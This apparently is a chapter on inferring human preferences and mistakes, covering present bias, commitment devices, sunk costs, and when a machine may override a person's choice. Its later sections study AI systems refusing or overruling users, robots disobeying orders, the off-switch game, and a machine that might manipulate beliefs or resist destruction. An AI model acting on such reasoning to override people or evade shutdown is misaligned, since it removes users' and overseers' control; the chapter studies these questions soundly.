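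With more days, the value of waiting depends on all the chances that remain, so changing the costs affects every earlier decision. Heidhues and Strack assume that the payoff from doing the task comes from the same distribution each day. They show that the person acts when today's payoff exceeds the value of waiting, and that this value never rises as the deadline approaches. The probability that someone who hasn't yet finished will do so on a given day therefore never falls.

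They then prove the converse, that for any β, any δ and any sequence of such probabilities that never falls, some distribution of payoffs produces that sequence. For a sophisticated person, they place the possible payoffs at the thresholds, choose how likely each is to match the observed probabilities, and solve the resulting linear equations. For a naive person, they guess the thresholds, construct payoffs that match the observations, and calculate the thresholds those payoffs would produce. For some guess, the calculated thresholds equal the guessed ones, and the payoffs constructed from that guess are the ones they need.

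This is a stronger warning than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in one respect. Their theorem allows any planner, including absurd ones, but here the observer already knows that the person follows the present-bias model and knows the exact probability of finishing on each day.

A rush before the deadline is therefore weak evidence of present bias, though earlier researchers had taken it as a sign. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, two people have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One is consistent over time and the other has a β of 0.8, and the hassle of paying varies a little differently for each. Both have about a 73 percent chance of paying on the last day if they haven't already, and their chances differ by less than half a percentage point on every day.

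Economists often get around the problem by assuming a convenient shape for the variation in payoffs. Heidhues and Strack calculated what would happen if an observer made such an assumption about a person with no present bias, whose payoffs followed a uniform distribution over five days. The observer knew the average payoff, how much payoffs varied, and that δ was 1.

| Assumed distribution of payoffs | Estimated β |
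|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63–0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56–0.57 |

The normal distribution fits the behaviour almost perfectly, so the observer would have no sign of the error. In a variant where the true β was 0.9, the estimates became less accurate as the observer saw more days.

Present bias may still cause a lot of procrastination, as Heidhues and Strack emphasize, but showing this takes other data. An observer could ask each day how much the person would pay to have someone else take over the task. As the chances to do the task run out, the value of waiting drops faster for someone who is waiting for a more convenient day than for someone who is merely impatient. Even this method needs a long record of answers. In their example, five days of answers are consistent with any β from 0.82 to 1.28, though 20 days give a close estimate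 if the observer knows δ.

### Deadlines that people set themselves

Commitment devices could provide more direct evidence. Within the present-bias model, someone who pays to restrict his own later choices must be time-inconsistent. A sophisticated Omar would pay up to 2 today for a binding arrangement to file tomorrow. A naive Omar would pay nothing, because he expects to file anyway. Refusing a commitment therefore doesn't show that someone is consistent. Refusing an earlier deadline doesn't show this either, because in Heidhues and Strack's setting even a sophisticated person with present bias never wants one. A later deadline gives him more chances of a day when the task is less burdensome.

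For two decades the best-known evidence was a 2002 paper by Ariely and Wertenbroch. They reported that people set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them, and that evenly spaced deadlines imposed by someone else improved their work more. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on September 2, 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

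In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Data Colada bloggers Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) examined the data from an experiment in which 60 people proofread three texts. Of the 20 people who had only a final deadline, 18 had exactly the same number of corrections on each text as someone else in the group. The bloggers concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up, and they reached a similar conclusion about a classroom study in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026). Wertenbroch, who the bloggers say never had access to the data, asked the journal to retract the paper. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged serious anomalies and wrote that his remaining records could not explain them. A learner should give the paper's results no weight.

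Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people. Among those who could set their own deadlines, 93 percent set binding ones for the first two texts and 89 percent for the third. But neither these deadlines nor imposed ones appreciably changed how well people did. Many people never finished, and even the group with evenly spaced deadlines, which submitted the most, handed in only 52 percent of the texts.

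Deadlines can also make people less likely to finish a task. Burger, Charness and Lynham found in *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower* (2010) that regular deadlines did not reduce procrastination on a long task. According to Hyndman and Bisin's summary, participants could earn $95 by studying for 75 hours over five weeks, and about 40 percent of those with weekly targets succeeded, compared with over 60 percent of those without. In their own earlier experiment, Hyndman and Bisin found that people with strict deadlines waited until the deadline was near and then ran out of time because they had misjudged the task's difficulty.

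So people want deadlines, but these studies give little reason to think that deadlines help them finish their work. The phone limits that Allcott and colleagues tested were more effective, perhaps because they blocked the tempting activity, which a deadline does not do.

### Why people accept commitments

Wanting a commitment may not be a sign of self-knowledge. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2021), Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts that penalized them for missing a target number of gym visits. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. Someone who skips the gym because of present bias has no reason to accept a contract to go less often.

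Whether people accepted a contract also had little to do with how time-inconsistent they were, or thought they were. When Carrera and colleagues gave people information that made them more aware of their own time inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. Demand should have risen if people had been accepting contracts because they understood this about themselves. The researchers conclude that many people accepted because they valued the contracts imprecisely or held false beliefs. They estimate that offering the contracts made people worse off on balance, and that paying people for each visit would have increased exercise by the same amount more efficiently.

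People who partly understand their present bias can do worse than those who don't understand it at all. Suppose Omar thinks his β is 0.55 when it is really 0.5. He expects filing to seem worth −0.5 tomorrow, so he agrees to a penalty of 0.7, due immediately if he doesn't file. When tomorrow comes, filing seems worth −1, so he takes the penalty and still has the form to do. In the field experiment in *When Commitment Fails*, people on low incomes chose their own savings plans and penalties, and 55 percent defaulted and lost money. One possible explanation is that, like Omar, they had chosen penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems.

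A learner should therefore test a commitment before treating it as evidence of present bias. It could also offer Omar the opposite contract, which penalizes filing early instead of late, explain both, and see whether he would sign the same one again after living with it for a while. If he would accept either penalty just as readily, his signature is weak evidence of whether he wants to file early or late.

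### Incentives that offset short-sightedness

Instead of restricting people, a machine could make the worthwhile choice more attractive at once. In 2019 Falk Lieder and three co-authors tested computer-generated incentives for this purpose, which they called cognitive prostheses. The computer works out V, the most that a person can expect to gain from a given situation onwards, and awards points for each action equal to

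γV(next situation) − V(present situation),

where γ is the probability that the person gets to continue. Like the additions to reward that a learner can't detect from behaviour, these points leave the best plan unchanged. Here that is an advantage, since nobody can collect extra points by departing from it.

For example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance each night that Omar's employer will go bankrupt and never pay him. Filing today is worth −6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3, so V is 3 before he files and 10 on the morning the money is due. He gets 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 points for filing and 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 for waiting. Subtracting 6 for the tedium of the form leaves 0 for filing, against −0.3 for waiting, so he would file even if he cared only about today.

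In one experiment, 111 people had ten days to complete five writing assignments for a $20 bonus. Some had a plain to-do list, some got the same number of points for every assignment, and the rest saw the computed incentives as points or virtual dollars. Of those who saw the computed incentives, 85 percent finished all five assignments, compared with 56 percent of the others. The incentives mainly helped people start. With them, 87 percent completed a first assignment, compared with 60 percent without them, and nearly everyone who completed one went on to finish the rest.

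Another experiment added five equally demanding assignments that together paid only $1. Of the people with computed incentives, 11 percent worked on the $1 project, compared with 33 percent of those with a plain list and 42 percent of those whose points depended only on an assignment's length. The computed incentives did not significantly increase the share who finished the $20 project. People who received them did not report feeling less free or more manipulated, though few people answered those questions.

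These are good results for a method of helping people reach a known goal. The experimenters knew the goal because they had set the bonus, but a machine helping Omar would need to know beforehand that he values the money at 10 and avoiding the form at 6. The experiments also don't show why people had delayed, because points can help either by outweighing present bias or by sparing people the effort of working out which task matters. Calculating the points exactly quickly becomes infeasible as real to-do lists gain projects and tasks, so Lieder and colleagues later developed a faster method.

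### The planner and the doer

Suppose Omar agrees on Sunday to file on Monday, but on Monday he wants to wait. The planner has a good deal of support, because Omar objects only on Monday. On Sunday, filing on Monday is worth 2 to him, and on Tuesday he would be glad to have the money. But counting days assumes that each day's preference should count equally, although only Monday's Omar has to fill in the form.

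The doer also knows things that the planner didn't. If Omar wakes up on Monday with a migraine, the effort of filing the form might be 12 that day and 6 on Tuesday. Filing on Monday would then leave him 2 worse off, while filing on Tuesday would leave him 4 better off, even with no present bias. If he had known this on Sunday, he would have chosen Tuesday.

A sensible standard would combine the planner's patience with the doer's knowledge, so that Omar waits when the form is unusually unpleasant today and files when his only reason to wait is that he would have to do the work today. But only Omar can tell how unpleasant the form is on a given day. The observer in Heidhues and Strack's theorem can't see this, and if Omar is present-biased, he may sincerely describe an ordinary Monday as a terrible one.

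A machine could partly avoid this problem by letting him move the deadline with a day's notice, with exceptions for emergencies such as the migraine. Present bias wouldn't lead him to swap one future day for another, so a request made in advance is better evidence of a real obstacle. If he keeps postponing the deadline even with notice, present bias alone can't explain it. He may expect the form to get easier, which a reminder could correct, or the money may not be worth the trouble to him, in which case his delay wasn't a mistake.

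## Sunk costs under the rival standards

Tomas, another invented case, wants to finish restoring a sailing boat, though finishing seems not to be worth it. He has already spent 80. Finishing would cost 20 more, and the boat would then be worth 15 to him. Unfinished, it is worth nothing. He can't get the 80 back whatever he does, so it is a sunk cost. Stopping now is worth 0 and finishing is worth 15 − 20 = −5, so an expected-utility maximizer would stop. Including the 80 lowers both totals equally, to −80 and −85, so it doesn't affect the choice.

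If Tomas carries on, a learner with this standard discards his choice as evidence of what the boat is worth to him, and a machine acting for him would stop the work. Neither follows if having finished is itself worth at least 5 to him. As with regret in the Allais gambles, a learner can always add such a value to explain the choice as rational, so it needs other evidence that the value is real.

Doody's *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* says that someone honours a sunk cost if she continues a project she would have dropped, all else being equal, had she put nothing into it. Tomas honours one if he finishes his half-restored boat but would not have finished the same boat had he received it as a gift. Researchers can't tell this from his actual choice, so they have to vary what people have already spent.

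### What the experiments found

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports the best-known field experiment on sunk costs. Sixty people asked for a season ticket at a university theatre, and the seller charged them $15, $13 or $8 at random. The analysis excluded six people who came as couples. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discounted groups. Over the last five, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences could be due to chance.

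This is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Even the early differences are statistically significant only if one assumes beforehand that a higher price could not reduce attendance. *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) adds that a higher price may have led buyers to expect better plays.

Imaginary cases produce larger effects. Arkes and Blumer asked students to picture an airline that had almost finished a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last million. When the airline had spent nothing yet, only 10 of 60 would have spent a million on such a plane. But *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025) tested widely used stories of this kind on 395 people and reported that they don't measure a single tendency reliably. So a learner shouldn't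 infer from one answer how someone treats sunk costs in general.

With real stakes, the sunk-cost effect is often small or absent. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite field experiments with water treatment, mosquito nets and tutorials in which people who had paid more did not use them more. In their own online experiment, 1,806 people bought a ticket to a paid counting task. A random draw then set the price at $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, so people could not infer anything about the task from the price. People charged higher prices spent only about 1.1 minutes longer on the task, on an average of about 14 minutes, and chance could just about explain even that difference. On YouTube, the same researchers varied the wait before people could skip an advertisement. Longer waits had no overall effect on how long people watched, and more people left before the video began.

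Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect for mental effort in *Throwing good effort after bad*. In two experiments, 36 and 89 people solved arithmetic problems to advance projects with a known chance of earning a reward. They were more willing to solve a second problem for a project they had already worked on than a first problem for a new one. However, they reached the second problem only after agreeing to the first, so some of the difference may arise because they were already in the mood to work.

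### Reasons to finish

Tomas may care what becomes of the work already done, which he can still affect. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defended this kind of concern in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes one of Kelly's examples, in which a person would prefer that other people's sacrifices for a worthwhile goal not be in vain. Suppose Tomas's late brother did most of the work on the boat, and seeing it put to use is worth 8 to Tomas. Finishing is then worth 15 + 8 − 20 = 3. This is consistent with the expected-utility standard, which allows people to care about the past as well as the future.

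Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) points out that Kelly aims less to defend honouring sunk costs as such than to show that actions usually described that way can be rational. Not all past spending seems worth redeeming, though. Redeeming a brother's labour seems a better reason to act than redeeming money spent on the wrong paint, so a learner can't assume that every sunk cost gives Tomas a reason to redeem it.

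Doody's defence starts with examples in which people feel pressure to honour some sunk costs but not others. Someone who bought a $100 opera ticket and would now rather stay at home feels she ought to go. She would feel no such pressure if a cashier had mistakenly given her the ticket instead of $100 in change, although she would have lost the same amount. She also wouldn't feel any pressure to wear a rented raincoat on a sunny camping trip.

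Doody explains the difference by what people can hide. Someone who goes to the opera can hide that her plans went wrong, because nobody can see that she would rather be at home. Wearing the raincoat would only show that she had expected rain. She wants to hide that her choices led to an outcome worse, by her own judgment, than one she could have reached by choosing differently. This can happen to a perfectly rational person who is unlucky. But people depend on cooperation, and someone whose plans seem to work out is a more attractive partner. Doody argues that social creatures would therefore come to care deeply about having a plausible story in which they chose well, even when they are its only audience. If people care about this as much as Doody thinks, satisfying the desire is no more irrational than spending money to keep a friend.

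But explaining why people have a desire doesn't show that they would endorse it. Tomas might be dismayed to learn that he was about to spend 20 to avoid looking foolish. Doody cites studies in which the sunk cost effect shrank once everyone involved could see that continuing was worse than never having started. This fits Doody's account, since people had nothing left to hide, but the effect could also have shrunk because people noticed their mistake.

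Past spending can also affect what a rational person should expect. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) points to information, reputation, and limits on money and time. A boatbuilder who abandons jobs may lose customers. Someone who has spent most of his savings on one boat can't afford to start another. Someone who knows a key is in one of ten drawers and has searched nine should open the tenth, even if a one-in-ten chance of finding the key would not have justified opening it at the start. These reasons all concern the future, so whether they are sound depends on whether the expectations behind them are accurate.

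In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely (2011) treat a sunk cost as a memory aid. A doctoral student may have forgotten why she enrolled but know she has spent five years on her degree, which suggests she had good reasons. They tested the idea on 100 business students, who first decided which of 20 projects to start and later decided which to complete. Each project was worth 7 or 12, and cost 1 or 6 to start and 1 or 10 to complete. By the second stage, the students could hardly remember which projects were worth 12.

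Suppose a project is worth either 7 or 12 to a student, and completing it costs 10. If she paid 6 to start it, she can infer that it is worth 12, because she could at best have broken even on a project worth 7, so she should complete it. If she paid only 1, the project could be worth either amount. Its average value is then 9.5, less than the cost of completing it, so she should stop. As predicted, students were roughly 20 to 30 percent more likely to complete projects that had cost more to start.

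When the students knew a project's value for certain, they made the opposite error, more often abandoning the projects that had cost more. Baliga and Ely suggest that experience may have taught them to take a high initial cost as a sign of overruns. They also cite a survey in which petroleum geologists became less willing to continue exploring as the number of dry wells rose. A learner that assumed everyone is too reluctant to quit would misinterpret the choices of such people.

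People can also use their dislike of waste to discipline themselves. The Prindle Institute (2022) describes someone who buys a concert ticket on Friday to make sure she goes on Saturday. *Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device* discusses the same idea, which matters most for people with present bias.

### When one bias offsets another

In *Planning with Multiple Biases*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017) model someone who takes costly steps towards a reward. The cost of the next step feels b times as large as it is, so b = 2 has the same effect as a present bias β of 0.5. If she gives up, she feels an extra loss of λ times everything she has spent so far. A sophisticated planner foresees both biases, while a naive one expects to choose perfectly from the next step on.

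In their first example, a yoga class takes an effort of 10 and brings a benefit of 19. A basic gym membership costs 1 now and 2 at the class, and a deluxe one costs 4 now and nothing at the class. The best plan is to buy the basic membership and go, which is worth 19 − 13 = 6. Let b be 2 and λ be 0.5. When the day comes, the two memberships feel like this:

| | Going to the class | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
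| Basic | 19 − 24 = −5 | −0.5 |
| Deluxe | 19 − 20 = −1 | −2 |

She would go only if she had the deluxe membership. A sophisticated planner knows this, buys the deluxe membership, and ends up with 19 − 14 = 5. If a machine stopped her from minding the waste, giving up would always feel like 0. She would foresee staying at home with either membership, so she would buy neither and end up with 0.

The second example is a student with four weeks to complete three projects. Doing one project in a week costs 4, doing two costs 10, and completing all three is worth 17.5. With b = 2 and λ = 0.75, a naive student does one project in the second week and leaves the other two until the last week. In that last week, finishing feels like −2.5 and quitting like −3, so she finishes and ends up with 3.5. Without the sunk-cost bias, she would quit and end up with −4.

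A sophisticated student with both biases foresees the expensive rush at the end and doesn't take the class. Without the sunk-cost bias, she knows she would quit if she fell behind, so she does one project a week and gets 5.5. The final payoffs are:

| Planner | Both biases | Only sunk-cost bias removed | Only present bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, sophisticated | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Gym, naive | −1 | −1 | 6 |
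| Class, sophisticated | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Class, naive | 3.5 | −4 | 5.5 |

Correcting the sunk-cost bias alone therefore leaves the sophisticated gym member worse off by 5 and the naive student worse off by 7.5, although it helps the sophisticated student. A machine can't predict whether the correction will help or harm a person without information about her other biases and whether she is aware of them.

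Leaving the sunk-cost bias uncorrected isn't always safe either. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that naive planners with both biases can incur costs that grow exponentially with the size of the problem and far exceed the reward. Sophisticated planners fall short of the best plan by at most b − 1 times that plan's cost.

Removing present bias alone always leads to the best plan in this model, but only because nothing unexpected happens in it. A planner without present bias never starts anything she will later want to drop. If Tomas had started for good reasons and then found that the boat was worth less than he thought, a reluctance to quit could harm him even if he had no present bias. *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (2021) analyses such losses in a model where the results of each step are uncertain.

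The payoffs also presuppose a standard, because they count costs and rewards at their undiscounted values. When the person has to get up for yoga, going feels to her like a payoff of −1. Someone who doesn't accept the patient self's values as the standard could therefore deny that the cure made her worse off.

### Which reasons each standard accepts

A noisy-chooser learner infers which option is better from what people usually choose. It would infer from the two versions of the radar question, taken separately, that building the plane is better than not building it if the airline has already spent $9 million, but worse if it has spent nothing. It would therefore treat the past spending as a source of value, with no explanation of why it matters.

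The other standards depend on Tomas's reason:

| Why Tomas finishes | Expected utility | Informed, patient planner | Resource-rational | Tomas on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To put his brother's work to use | Correct if worth 5 to him | Same | Same | Correct if he stands by the wish |
| To avoid looking foolish | Correct if worth 5 to him | Same | Same | Mistaken if he disowns the wish |
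| To protect his reputation | Correct if he expects to gain 5 | Correct if he really would gain 5 | Correct if checking further wasn't worth the effort | Correct if he would still finish knowing the facts |
| Because he must have had good reasons to start | Correct if his memories support it | Mistaken if the boat is worth only 15 | Correct if keeping notes would have cost more than it saved | Mistaken if his old notes would change his mind |
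| To stay in the habit of finishing | Correct if quitting would cost him 5 in later lapses | Same, without discounting the lapses | Correct if the habit pays on average | Correct if he stands by the habit even here |

These distinctions are lost if a training set labels every such choice an error, as Horter and colleagues' BRU dataset does in its questions on the sunk cost fallacy. A judge that learned from such labels to discount Tomas's choice would do so whether he was finishing the boat for his brother or to save face.

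### Telling a commitment from a mistake

A false belief is the easiest mistake to test for. Arkes and Blumer found that students gave the radar plane a 41 percent chance of financial success if they had already invested in it and 34 percent if they had not. But Arkes and Hutzel, in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, told some people the exact chance of success, and the effect persisted. If Tomas still wants to finish the boat after learning what it will be worth, optimism doesn't fully explain his choice.

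A learner can also show him that the 80 is gone either way. Baliga and Ely describe an experiment with lottery tickets in which the sunk-cost effect almost disappeared once the researchers made this clear. Someone who changes his mind after seeing this was probably making a mistake by his own standard. Knowing the economist's rule may not prevent the effect, since Arkes and Blumer found it just as strong in students who had taken economics courses.

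In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell let people who had earned a lottery by working swap it for one that was better in every respect, and 23 percent refused. The researchers attribute only about a third of these refusals to people's general attachment to what they own. Keeping a worse lottery serves no obvious commitment, so a learner can more readily presume a mistake there than with a boat.

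People often say they want to avoid waste. In one scenario tested by Zhu and Feldman in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, participants rated this as the most important reason for their choice. For Tomas, the reason is ambiguous. If he means that he doesn't want to lose money, pointing out that finishing would lose him 5 more should change his mind. If he means that he can't bear to see good work rot, he has a reason of Kelly's kind.

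An alternative that serves only one of Tomas's possible reasons can help the learner tell them apart. Suppose a sailing school offers to finish the boat at its own expense and keep it. If Tomas mainly wants his brother's work put to use, accepting gives him the full 8, compared with 3 for finishing the boat himself, so he should accept. If he refuses, he may want to finish the boat himself, or he may be reluctant to give away something he has paid for. The learner could then ask whether he would still want to finish it himself if his brother had left it to him half-restored and he had spent nothing on it. If he would, he isn't continuing because of the 80.

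## When an inferred mistake justifies acting against a choice

Suppose a machine concludes that Ana's second video is a mistake, because she meant to watch one and then practise. When she asks for it, the machine can lock the screen, play the video after reminding her that she meant to practise, ask whether she is sure, or simply obey. Only locking the screen prevents her from acting on her choice. That requires more justification than the judgement that she is mistaken, because the machine may have misjudged her and because most people dislike being overruled even when they are wrong.

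### What blind obedience costs

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out what people give up if a machine always obeys. In each round of their model, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot may take a different one. The value of an action to her is a weighted sum of its features, such as a road's speed and scenery. She knows the weights, but the robot must infer them from her orders. The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is how much better its actions are for her, on average, than the ones she ordered.

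Her orders follow the Boltzmann formula. Milli and colleagues measure the noise in these orders as 1/α, the inverse of precision, so the noise value of 2 in their simulations is a precision of 0.5.

The best robot averages the possible weights by how probable the human's orders so far make them, then takes the action that is best under that average. Theorem 1 shows that its autonomy advantage is never negative, since it can always choose to follow the order. Theorem 3 shows that it obeys every order if and only if she is perfectly rational. If she never errs, all the weights that fit her past orders also make her current order the best action, so their average does too. If she does err, the robot eventually learns the weights well enough to do what she would have ordered without the errors.

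For example, suppose either the fast road or the scenic road is worth 1 more to a car's owner, with each equally likely at first, and she orders the better one 70 percent of the time. She orders the fast road on four trips and the scenic road on the fifth. Together, the five orders make it about 93 percent likely that she prefers the fast road. A car that maximizes her expected value therefore takes the fast road on the fifth trip, for an expected gain of 0.85 over following her order.

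But perhaps her mother came along on the fifth trip and wanted to see the coast. If the car's model has no feature for passengers, the car can only treat the order as a slip. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they should have, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

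They also devised a test for missing features. If a robot has the right features, the weights that best fit any single order should nearly always recommend that order. The robot obeys its first ten orders while it checks this, and keeps obeying if too many of them fail the test. In the simulations, the test helped robots that lacked features and did not hurt the others.

However, the test can't detect a wrong standard. Ana's ten evenings would pass it, because each evening on its own fits some preference. A robot that treated them as orders with random errors would conclude that she prefers videos and start a video when she asked for the piano. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

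### The off switch

A machine could announce its plan and let the person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot whose only goal is to serve a person has reason to do this rather than act at once or switch itself off.

Suppose a robot has a plan with a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10, and she can stop it. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits for her decision and she always judges correctly, she stops only the bad plans, so waiting is worth 6. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting only if e is below 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should wait only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the plan's value has reason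 to wait only for someone perfectly rational.

A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, for example, should not offer the child an off switch. But a machine that judges people's choices by the wrong standard of reasoning could conclude that an adult should not have one either. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) draws attention to cases where a robot is too certain of what a person wants and also believes she is irrational.

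The standard determines how often a person seems to be wrong. If quitting is worth the withdrawal, a patient planner's standard counts every cigarette Mara smokes as a mistake, so a machine using it would have little reason to ask her before throwing her cigarettes away. Under Becker and Murphy's account she makes no mistakes, so the machine would always have reason to ask. Designers may choose a standard only to interpret behaviour, but it can also affect whether people can stop the machine.

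### Protecting people's power to pursue goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a machine that considers many goals a person might have, without inferring what she actually wants. It estimates her chance of reaching each goal, with a discount for delay. To calculate her power, it raises each chance to an exponent above 1, so that reliable options count for more, then adds the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can reach any one of four goals with certainty has a power of 2. The machine favours actions that preserve or increase people's power, especially that of people who have little.

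Such a machine would ask for confirmation and then obey. In one of their examples, a person gives or confirms the wrong order 10 percent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching her goal by 1 percent. By their formula, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891 if the machine obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. It would also limit the number of options it offers, because people choose less reliably from long lists.

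This approach avoids deciding whether Ana's videos are mistakes, but it still needs an error model. To estimate her chance of reaching a goal, the machine has to predict how she would act if she had that goal, including how often she would slip. Because the machine ignores people's actual goals, it can also act against what they want. Heitzig and Potham expect it to provide the means of self-harm only if the person will most probably not use them that way. It might therefore refuse to buy cigarettes for Victor, the willing addict, because illness would reduce his later power.

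They also acknowledge that the machine might manipulate people's beliefs about one another, and that it would often let people pause it but would usually prevent them from destroying it. Their results come from mathematical analysis of simple situations, and they leave tests with real people to later work.

### Leaving people to make their own mistakes

*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) describes an ideal that most economists share, which is that they should override a person's own view of what she wants only for the sake of other people. Someone who thinks people are sometimes wrong about what is good for them can still accept this ideal, because they value people's autonomy or doubt that anyone else knows better.

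Under Robert Sugden's opportunity criterion, from his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, a person's welfare increases whenever she gains an option without losing any. Joe can see that a cafeteria with both cake and fruit serves him better than one with only cake, whatever he feels like at lunch, so nobody has to find out which he really prefers. Sugden addresses his advice to Joe and his fellow citizens rather than to a planner who manages them, so each of them must be able to accept it. A machine that followed the criterion would look for ways to add options and would need no theory of Joe's mistakes.

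The criterion gives less guidance when every alternative leaves a person with the same options. For example, someone has to put either the cake or the fruit at the front of the counter, and Joe can choose either food either way.

Thoma argues that economists can keep the ideal and still say that some options are better for a person than others. She defends Bernheim and Rangel's method, which sets aside only clear mistakes and leaves the rest of the ranking incomplete. In Bernheim's later version, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood her options or their consequences, given the information she had, and would have chosen differently if she had understood them. The method does not correct the person's ultimate concerns. Its definition of a mistake would cover a shopper who misread a label in front of him, but not someone who understood the Allais gambles and made the common choices,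 or Tomas if he knows that the boat will lose him money and wants to finish it for his brother.

This is a sensible limit on what a machine should call a mistake, but Thoma points out that overriding a choice because of such a mistake is still a kind of paternalism. If we defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, it isn't obvious why we should override people who are wrong about how to get it. A machine can usually avoid the problem by telling the shopper what the label says and letting him choose.

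Obedience can also do harm. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to promote long-term well-being, objects to assistants that equate respect for autonomy with following prompts. It cites studies that link focusing on oneself with depression and anxiety, and focusing on others with well-being. The studies are weak evidence against obedience because they don't compare people whose assistants obeyed them with people whose assistants didn't. The paper also warns that people may resist heavy-handed guidance.

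A better objection is that a machine can't always obey. If Ana asks it at breakfast to keep the screen locked all evening, and then at eight that evening asks it to unlock the screen, it has to disobey one of the requests. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the wider issue of who should define a good life, and lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates.

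### When the machine is unsure which standard is right

Two of the earlier accounts of Ana's choices differ on how much practising is worth to her on an evening when she would ask for a video. If her choices are just noisy, a video is worth 4 to her and practising is worth 3.33. If she discounts hyperbolically and her patient self has authority, a video is worth 4 and practising is worth 10. The machine assigns probability q to the patient account and 1 − q to the noise account.

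Wrongly playing the video leaves her 6 worse off, while wrongly making her practise leaves her only 0.67 worse off. If only these losses mattered, the machine should refuse her the video whenever q is above 10 percent. Most people would find this intolerable, which suggests that the calculation leaves something out. Being refused is unpleasant and makes her trust the machine less. If this is as bad for her as losing 3, whichever account is right, the machine should refuse only when q is above 55 percent. If it is as bad as losing 6 or more, the machine should never refuse.

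The machine could also offer at breakfast to lock the screen for the evening. Suppose she accepts half the time if the patient account is right and never if the noise account is right. Suppose also that the offer itself makes her 0.2 worse off, and that she doesn't mind a lock she chose herself.

| What the machine does | If the noise account is right | If the patient account is right |
|---|---|---|
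| Plays the video | 4 | 4 |
| Refuses, so she practises | 3.33 − 3 = 0.33 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Offers a lock at breakfast, then does as she says | 3.8 | 6.8 |

The offer is best when q is between about 7 and 95 percent. It also gives the machine evidence about which account is right, whereas a machine that always refused would never observe what she would have chosen.

The figures are invented, but asking remains better than refusing over a wide range of values because a good question takes little effort and prevents much of the harm. The case for refusing is stronger when there is no time to ask, when the person can't understand the question, as with the toddler, or when a mistake would be very harmful and impossible to undo. It is also stronger when the person requested the refusal beforehand, provided she can change that arrangement with some notice.

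Comparing values across standards is risky, though. On a third account, practising might be worth 1,000 to Ana. Even at a probability of 1 percent, that account would outweigh the other two and justify refusing her every video. A machine therefore needs to limit how much any one account can affect its decision, and Ana's choices don't determine that limit. Heitzig and Potham avoid a similar problem in comparisons between people by measuring the chance of reaching each goal on a scale from 0 to 1.

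### Developers' current rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic also uses it to train them. It says people may rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. But someone who has said they want to improve their own skills might not endorse having Claude write it for them.

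This makes the test for acceptable reliance whether the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude has to predict the answer or ask. Askell and colleagues say Claude should consider people's long-term well-being but shouldn't assume too much about what they "really" want, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concern but should fix it that way. Similarly, if someone plans a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude can voice its concern but should respect their decision. When Claude does depart from what people ask, it should normally raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own.

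Askell and colleagues also suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them, which is a practical way to handle uncertainty about standards. If 300 of them would later regret a second video and 700 would not, a brief reminder would serve the group better than a refusal or silence.

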